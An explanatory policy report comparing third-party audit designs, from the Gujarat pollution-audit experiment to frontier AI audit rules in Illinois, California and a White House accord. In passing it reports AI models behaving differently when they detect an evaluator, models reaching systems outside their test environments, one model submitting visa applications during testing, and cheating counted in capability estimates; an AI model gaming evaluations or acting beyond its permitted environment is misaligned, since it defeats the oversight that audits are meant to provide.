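Duflo and colleagues also tested extra government inspections. Plants in that experiment received 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and the regulator cited them for violations more than twice as often. In preliminary results, pollution fell about half as much as it had with the better audits, and the fall was not statistically significant. The two estimates are too imprecise to establish that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

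The new system made auditors more honest, but it did not reduce the number of missing reports. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of plants under the new system filed no audit, a share similar to that under the old system. Many of these plants said, as employers did in New York, that the rule did not apply to them.

### What the design cannot separate

Random assignment, the central fund and back-checks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. Their arguments are persuasive, but the experiment did not test them. If auditors were merely paid more, they could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would have to outweigh the business auditors gain from a reputation for leniency,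 and a central fund would not stop plants from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

Pay for accuracy began a year later than the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started. There was no such jump under the old system. The timing suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not randomize them, and they had also drawn a new set of auditors at the start of that year. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system.

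Duflo and colleagues prefer moderately frequent back-checks with moderate penalties to very rare checks with enormous penalties, though the latter could in theory save a regulator money. When a verdict on an auditor depends on very few checks, bribing the back-checker becomes both easier and more valuable. Their advice is a reason not to rely on liability alone to keep AI auditors honest.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The central fund's money came from research funding, so the experiment didn't test whether industry would pay into one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator adopted part of the design in 2015, when it issued guidelines requiring random assignment. J-PAL is the research network that Duflo directs, so it is not a neutral source on the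 policy's merits. The guidelines are good evidence that the regulator considered random assignment practical, but not that the gains in accuracy lasted.

The new system was fairly cheap. Proper audits cost about $400 more per plant per year, and back-checks about $180. The researchers tentatively estimated a total cost of $1,300 per plant, including some pollution-control equipment, and a benefit of $7,300. They based the value of cleaner air and water on pollution charges in China and Colombia, so the benefit could easily be much larger or smaller.

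### Evidence from accounting and credit ratings

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The evidence from finance therefore mostly concerns milder remedies than ending this practice.

The best-known such reform is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. The act limits the other services that a firm may sell to a company it audits. Raji and colleagues cite research that supports this limit. It found that auditors did lower-quality work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later, and that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives whose companies bought other services from them.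 But another study found that the prospect of selling more services did not affect the quality of experts' reports for companies facing a takeover. The EU's rules for platform audits include a similar limit, which seems justified on this evidence.

Sarbanes–Oxley also requires the lead audit partner to rotate, so a different person leads the audit while the firm keeps the client. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had supported compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. One study that Raji and colleagues describe found few overall benefits from partner rotation, but companies did correct their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that a new partner notices things the old one missed.

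Rotation also means losing knowledge. An auditor who has spent years with a company knows how its systems fit together and where problems might be hidden, while a newcomer may need months just to understand how a large platform handles data for housing advertisements. Research on food inspection found the same trade-off, in which frequent contact may make inspectors more expert but also makes pressure and bribery more likely. Gujarat's experience doesn't clearly support the case for or against rotation. It had a three-year limit and widespread false reporting, but nobody tested what would have happened without the limit.

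The evidence for inspecting auditors is more encouraging. Audit firms that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could inspect did better work than firms it could not inspect, which typically audited foreign companies. This comparison was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it agrees with the Gujarat result that auditors are more careful when someone may check their work.

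Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. At another agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex loan bundles was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued ratings. Both results fit the theory that the hope of future fees affects judgment.

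In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because of a bad rating, but it could still take its next bond to a different agency.

### Which AI audits resemble a pollution test

A pollution reading has agreed units, a legal limit and a standard method, so a second reading can show that the first was false. Among AI audit measures, New York's bias ratios are the most similar. Anyone with the applicants' data can easily recalculate a ratio, and a public office could assign auditors at random and charge employers a standard fee. But New York's main problem is missing audits, which the Gujarat reforms did not reduce.

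Frontier AI has few measures of this kind. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than 20-fold depending on how METR counted cheating, so two honest teams could disagree just as widely. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have a reason to guess what the other would do instead of using the method it considered best.

A back-check could still confirm narrower facts, such as whether a test on a particular version of a model gives the score the auditor reported. This is easier in one respect than checking a factory, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's wastewater may change before the second team arrives. Both kinds of check can mislead if the plant or model performs better during the test than it usually does. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day,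 and some AI models behave differently when they detect an evaluator.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Forty-two firms were auditing the plants in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Frontier AI has only a handful of specialist organizations, and a random draw could send experts on deception to assess defenses against biological weapons. Separate draws for each specialty would prevent that, but some draws might have only one or two candidates.

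Small numbers weaken back-checks as well. If c is the share of reports that a second team checks at random and n is the number of false reports an auditor files, the chance that at least one false report gets a check is

1 − (1 − c)^n

If second teams repeat 20 percent of audits, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked. A frontier auditor that completes only two audits a year, both false, has a 36 percent chance. Raising that to 89 percent would require second teams to repeat about two-thirds of all audits, and the field does not have enough people to do that.

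Gujarat's regulator could also shut down the worst-polluting plants, so these plants had a reason to respond to honest reports. If an AI developer faces no comparable penalty, a more accurate audit would inform the public but might not change the company's behavior.

### Appointment by a public body

A public body could choose auditors for their expertise instead of assigning them at random. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify. The comparison did not measure how well these arrangements worked.

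On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or auditors they appoint, carry out the most critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle more standard work, such as reviews of a company's management and security. For appointed audits, a public body could keep a pool of accredited experts and assign them to audits that suit their skills.

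An auditor appointed by a public body still has to impress that body to get more work. According to Stein and colleagues, this encourages quality, whereas wanting to be reappointed by the auditee encourages leniency. This assumes that the public body wants accurate reports. A government eager for its country's AI companies to succeed might prefer lenient ones, so it should publish its reasons for each appointment and dismissal.

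A government that appoints auditors would still need its own experts, because officials must be able to judge an audit to choose a good auditor. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public staff if the risks remain high and a few companies dominate the market. They scaled the staffing of other US regulators to an AI industry with annual revenue of $25 billion. This gave 100 to 200 people if AI resembles medical devices, 600 to 900 if it resembles aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 if it resembles nuclear cybersecurity. The range is wide because the method is rough, as they acknowledge.

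### Levies on developers

The people who pay for an audit need not control the auditor. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues recommended charging plants for audits and back-checks and treating non-payment as an offense. The regulator already charged plants for the samples it took itself. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public AI institutes and outside auditors from both public money and industry fees. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company being audited. Insurers could also provide money.

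A levy works only if a developer cannot reduce it by complaining about its auditor. Gujarat could have spread the cost over hundreds of plants, but a fund for frontier audits might depend on a handful of large companies. One of them could threaten to stop paying or move abroad, and the fund could lose much of its income if it did. A legal duty to pay, a reserve and some public money would weaken such a threat. The levy could be based on a company's revenue or computing power, so that small developers pay less than large ones.

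### A randomly drawn second team

Where expertise is scarce, it may be better to randomly assign only the team that checks the original audit. The original auditors could stay with a developer for several years and learn its systems. A public body would then select some of their conclusions without warning and choose a qualified outside team at random to check them. The second team would have the same access as the first and be paid from the fund.

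The second team should not be in line for the first team's job, or it would gain by finding fault. Gujarat avoided this by using engineering colleges, which were certified to audit a different class of plant. In AI, universities or government institutes could do the second check. The field is so small that they would still know many of the people whose work they were checking, so the public body would have to exclude close colleagues and recent employees from the draw.

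When the teams disagree about a judgment, neither result is automatically correct. The public body could ask both teams to explain their methods and then publish the disagreement. It could reserve penalties for false statements about the work, such as claiming a test that the first team never ran. This would be a weaker deterrent than Gujarat's, but it would not punish auditors for unpopular conclusions that later prove correct.

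### The cost in delay and bureaucracy

Drawing auditors at random is easy. Duflo and colleagues point out that Gujarat's regulator could do it in Microsoft Excel. In AI, most of the delay would come from checking auditors' conflicts of interest, arranging security clearances and teaching a new team how a developer's systems work. Stein and colleagues describe public tendering as inflexible, and suggest agreeing terms with a pool of experts beforehand to speed up appointments.

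Appointing a new audit team for every model would work poorly for AI. If each appointment took three months and the developer released a new model every two, the public body would have to hold up releases or accept audits of models that the company had already replaced. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's business. A fixed term of two or three years, during which the developer could not dismiss the auditor, would let the team start work before a release date is set. The team would also have more time to become friendly with the developer's staff, so occasional checks by outsiders would be more important.

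## The Illinois audit law and the White House accord

In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and six companies promised the White House they would do the same. Both arrangements let the developer choose its auditor. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the Illinois law, requires yearly audits from 2028 and sets rules for access, fees and publication. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the companies signed on September 29, should put auditors in place a year earlier but has almost no rules about what the auditors do.

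### Whom the Illinois law covers

The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The first threshold measures computing rather than ability, so a company that builds an equally capable model with fewer operations could avoid the audit.

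The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

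California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same two thresholds but do not require an audit. Both laws require large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a self-described policy commitment. A developer could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses third-party assessors.

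### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Illinois law requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

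The Illinois law keeps the auditee-pays model, and an auditor who reports bad news can still lose next year's work. Its rules are also looser than the EU's rules for platform audits. Illinois does not limit how many years an auditor may serve or explicitly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services. A court might decide that a large consulting contract is a "financial interest", but the Act does not define the term. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among members of the audit team, but the Act does not require the firm to replace those members.

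A developer could also drop a critical auditor after one year, as X did with FTI. But readers might notice the change, because each report must list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature.

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. A shortage of auditors makes it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient one, but specialist firms have so few possible clients that losing any of them would seriously hurt their business.

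Illinois already has part of what it would need to change how auditors are paid. From 2027, each large developer must pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency). Lawmakers could add audit fees to this levy and let the agency assign the auditors, which would bring the state's system much closer to the one tested in the Gujarat experiment. The agency would first need staff who could judge the quality of frontier AI auditors.

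### What the auditor may see

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable and similar to those Casper and colleagues proposed for protecting model weights.

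The right to unredacted documents is valuable because it will let an Illinois auditor compare a company's public and private accounts without depending on the company's goodwill. METR found that Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research differed from its private one, but METR could make that comparison only because Anthropic let it read both.

It is less clear whether "materials" include the model itself or interviews with engineers. An auditor could argue that it needs both to check whether the company did what it promised, and the developer could reply that its records are enough. The Act has no procedure for settling this dispute during the audit.

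### How a weak framework can pass

The Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The audit does not cover the Act's separate duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, although Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act.

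The Act requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum for how strict that approach must be. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend four weeks testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, while another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The first then gives its experts three weeks, and the second uses no outside experts. An auditor who applies the Act correctly could report a material deviation at the first company and none at the second.

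The first company could then face a penalty for breaking its own promise, even though it did more testing. Its lawyers would have good reason to recommend vaguer wording next time. Large online platforms in the EU benefit from the same problem when auditors accept the platforms' own definitions of legal terms.

Publication should restrain this somewhat, because critics can compare the frameworks, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. A candid auditor could use this assessment to say that a company had kept its promises but the promises were poor, though the Act attaches no penalty to such a finding.

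The strength of the evidence could also vary between audits. Auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the Act does not specify whether they must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It refers them to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in January Brundage and colleagues found no sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Readers will have to judge the evidence from the description of methods required in each report.

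### Redactions and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

If state officials ask for the report, the developer may make the same redactions in their copy. The Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. But an attorney general deciding whether to sue would have to work from the redacted version.

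The trade-secret exception could well permit redactions as heavy as those Anthropic made to METR's November report on its research speed. Giving the attorney general a full copy in confidence would let someone outside the company check whether the redactions were necessary, without revealing the secrets to competitors.

Only the attorney general can enforce the audit duty. A developer that skips the audit, publishes a noncompliant report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated one audit would cost at the second of their four assurance levels, so the penalty alone gives a developer little reason to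 pay for a thorough audit. The developer would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The 30-day publication deadline starts only when the developer receives the report. The first public reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028.

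### What six companies promised at the White House

The accord also goes by the name "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it provides for four layers of checks on frontier models:

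1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
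4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The reference to hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

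The September text had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. The statement names SpaceX, whereas the September reports named xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.

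| Date | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to have met and checked compliance |

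The auditor may thus start work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to check. Some companies already have safety policies that an auditor could use in the meantime. Others might ask the new auditor to help write the standards, and it would later be judging its own work. The board committee may also meet too early to see any audit results, since an auditor hired at the end of December would have had only a month to work.

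The commitments in Stan's list name no auditors. Anthropic may already have met the deadline, because METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working with it by October. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough to include them, and might even cover a test as limited as METR's ten-day examination of Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the accord leaves open

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications for assessors and to expect transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent quality checks. Her firm could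 gain business from such standards, but the gaps are real, and other published accounts of the accord do not supply the missing details.

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays | The developer | Apparently the developer |
| Standard | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Whether the controls work, with no common test |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No reported right |
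| Independence | No financial interest in each other, no fee tied to results | "Independent", without a definition |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No reported duty |
| Completion date | None, though a new audit is due every year | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None |

Eleven days before the companies signed, more than 100 researchers and other specialists endorsed stricter terms, set out in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, evaluators would have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no reward that depends on their findings. Each developer would admit several organizations with different expertise, and the evaluators would disclose their methods, findings and terms of access.

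The Illinois law meets the Forum's condition on rewards and partly meets the one on disclosure, but it requires only one auditor and lets the developer redact the report. The six companies could meet most of the Forum's conditions without waiting for a law by writing them into the contracts they sign this month and publishing those contracts. The team that audited pymetrics has already published its contract and budget.

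### One serious finding under each scheme

Suppose that in 2028 an auditor discovers that a developer's engineers used a new model throughout the company for two months before testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company had promised in its framework to run the test first. When the engineers ran it, the model gave expert-level help, though nobody has been hurt.

In Illinois, the auditor would report a material deviation to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish the redacted report and send it to the attorney general and the state agency. The developer could reasonably redact details of what the model can do, but it would struggle to justify redacting the fact that the test was late. The attorney general could then sue the developer for breaking its framework. The Act does not authorize the state to order the developer to stop using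 the model, though other laws might.

The public and the state might have to wait until the audit ended. The Act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but this finding would probably not qualify, because an incident must involve actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An employee who handles such risks could tell the attorney general sooner, with legal protection against retaliation. The Act gives outside auditors no such protection and lets the developer bind them to confidentiality.

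If the company had promised in its framework only to test the model "at an appropriate time", the auditor might find no deviation, and the attorney general would have a much weaker case.

Under the accord, the auditor would report to the board committee, which could press management to stop using the model that same day. This is much faster than a lawsuit. The Illinois law does not require the audit report to reach the board, so the accord could work better than the law at a company with conscientious directors.

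If the directors chose to do nothing, it is hard to see who else could act. Published accounts of the accord mention no duty to tell the task force, customers or the public. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. But those applications went to a government office, while a late safety test leaves no trace outside the company.

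Illinois may provide a partial remedy. The Act prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban appears to take effect in January 2027, a year before the audits. The attorney general might be able to sue a company that signed the accord if it announced that its auditor had found its biological safeguards sound when the auditor had found the opposite. A company that said nothing about the audit would face less legal risk.

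### Whether to start with a pledge

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. The difference of more than a year matters because three of the six companies had just disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems.

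Another advantage of the accord is that the companies agreed to it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An auditor needs help from a company's staff to understand its systems, and they may be more forthcoming with someone the company chose to invite. But a law can also have some industry support. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond that framework, so the endorsement may not extend to it.

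There is also a case for learning more before writing detailed rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and Krywko notes that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a law prescribed today's tests in detail, auditors could still be running them in 2028 after they had become useless. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered.

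Lawmakers can learn from the first audits only if they find out what happened in them. If the companies keep the reports, the contracts and their disputes with auditors private, only they and their auditors will learn from the experience directly, and everyone else will have to rely on their accounts. Publishing at least the scope and duration of each audit, and the access the auditors had, would make the argument for learning first much stronger.

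Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the voluntary approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. He is right that the accord does not make companies pay for any of the harm they cause others, but this is a reason to add a law, not to refuse the audits in the meantime.

A pledge can also make a law less likely by persuading politicians that they have dealt with the problem. The signs so far are mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

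For now, the accord cannot replace the Illinois audit. A developer may comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if the state has designated it as having audit and incident-reporting requirements at least roughly as strict as its own. The accord has no known rules on reporting incidents. Congress could still override state laws altogether, as some members have tried to do.

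The accord could nevertheless influence the Illinois audits. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and Illinois requires auditors to follow "best practices" without defining them. If the companies settle on short tests through an API and private reports to the board, a developer could cite that consensus in 2028 when its Illinois auditor asks for more.

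## State-licensed verification organizations

In Illinois, a developer can hire any auditor with "demonstrated competence" without official approval. Other proposals would have the government license auditors beforehand. Lawmakers usually call a licensed auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers would still choose and pay their IVO, but they could choose only from a list that the government controls.

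### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed this arrangement for AI in 2019 and call it a regulatory market. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that ordinary regulation of AI has two weaknesses. The first is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad legal demands into technical rules. The second is that they have therefore left much of the detail to standards bodies outside government, although many of the decisions are value judgments that voters should be able to influence, such as how much safety to trade for efficiency.

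Their scheme divides the work as follows:

1. The government decides what results it wants. It can set a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a license by demonstrating that their methods achieve those results.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and can choose which one.
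4. The government audits the private regulators against the results it set.

Besides auditing companies, these private regulators could write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalize violations. One that oversees banks might require each bank to let the regulator's software automatically sample transactions and test how the bank's AI is performing. Hadfield and Clark consider such tools essential and "unlikely to be built in the public sector". They also hope a private regulator could hold licenses in many countries, so governments would not have to agree on one set of global rules.

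The policy writer Dean Ball develops the idea for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball expects AI agents to let small teams, including teams of regulators, do much more. Nobody yet knows how best to use agents for regulation, so Ball wants private bodies to compete, which should aid "the societal discovery of new ways to govern with advanced AI". According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued for standards from outside experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology".

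Speed is probably the best argument for state-licensed verifiers. A test of a frontier model can become useless within months, and a licensed verifier could replace the test without waiting for a legislature.

Licensing is meant to discipline verifiers whose clients pay them. An ordinary auditor that offends a developer loses one client, but a licensed verifier that fails to meet the government's standards can lose the right to serve any developer. This threat is serious only if developers must use a licensed verifier, because otherwise they can use an unlicensed one.

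### What SB 813 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. The official text of SB 813 and Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, show that it became law. The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished without a date, reports that SB 813 failed, but it describes an early version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. That version failed only in the sense that the bill no longer includes the shield.

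The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and how they can lose the designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and are free from control by the companies they would assess. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result.

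No developer has to hire an IVO. SB 813 states this explicitly, and McNerney's press release calls the framework voluntary.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's more ambitious July version, under which a seven-member commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for companies that wanted to go well beyond it. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the changes but still considered a California framework for IVOs premature. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, approved the amended bill 37 to 0.

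California therefore kept the licensing from Hadfield and Clark's scheme but dropped the government-set outcomes and the requirement that companies buy regulatory services. The agency can judge whether a verifier seems competent, but it has no target for judging the safety of the verifier's clients. Each IVO will propose its own measures of risk, so private organizations will again make many of the value judgments, which is one of the problems that regulatory markets were supposed to solve.

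Audited companies still get some legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court can weigh the audit, but the company cannot use it to end the lawsuit. Oddly, the law mentions only that an audit took place and not its result, though a plaintiff's lawyer would presumably ask for it.

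### What the auditor registry demands

AB 1405 has more force. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor must file a description of its services, any certifications it holds, the laws under which it audits, the standards it applies, and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a warning that California does not endorse the auditor. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it.

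Registered auditors must also follow rules on independence:

- They may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- They may not evaluate systems or controls that they helped design or run.
- Their staff may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
- They may not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for that company in the previous 12 months.

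An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months after the audit. The final text lets them accept one right after the audit, provided that negotiations did not start before it ended.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. The Board of Accountancy, not the agency, investigates complaints against them.

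METR would probably have to register for some of its work. California requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so an evaluator that checks their compliance seems to be conducting a covered audit. Until 12 months had passed, METR could not then assign its recent hire from Anthropic to audit work that this person had taken part in there.

Each audit report must list the gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, which should make it harder to present a shallow audit as a thorough one. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company, and neither California law requires anyone to publish it.

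### Whether the ban could reach journalists and academics

Most audits done without a company's consent should fall outside the ban. Gender Shades, for example, counted errors in face-analysis software and did not examine anyone's legal compliance or internal controls.

The boundary is less clear when the law requires a feature that outsiders can test. California requires companies that make AI image generators to put a hidden disclosure in each image, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 images and checks how many contain the disclosure. The company could argue that its labeling software is a "system" necessary for compliance, and that the newspaper therefore conducted a covered audit without registering. The ban applies to any "person", paid or not, and has no exception for journalists or academics.

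A court would probably side with the newspaper. The word "internal" seems to apply to "systems" as well as "controls", and the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". Its other provisions are written for professionals with clients. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, explains that the registry would identify reliable auditors in case the law later required audits. The constitutional protection of the press would also help the newspaper.

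Academics who test a system for an advocacy group are somewhat more exposed, because they work on behalf of a third party. They could register, but they would then have to give the company the evidence for their results and keep that evidence for ten years. This would be awkward for a project that had promised volunteers that it would delete their data.

The law names no penalty for auditing without registration, and its investigation procedure covers only registered auditors. But even a weak legal claim can frighten people. AlgorithmWatch, for example, ended its Instagram project without any court ruling on whether the project was legal. The agency has until 2029 to adopt any regulations, and a sentence in them excluding research done without the company's cooperation would remove most of the doubt.

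### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

| Scheme | Stage | Must developers hire an IVO? | Help in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut | Enacted spring 2026 | No reported duty | Certification helps but is not a full shield |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Study under way | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest frontier developers | None reported |

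Connecticut's law creates a multi-year pilot program, according to AI Frontiers. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The pilot gives companies more reason to take part than California does, but it also makes an undeserved certificate more valuable, so a company that expects lawsuits might well pay extra for a lenient review.

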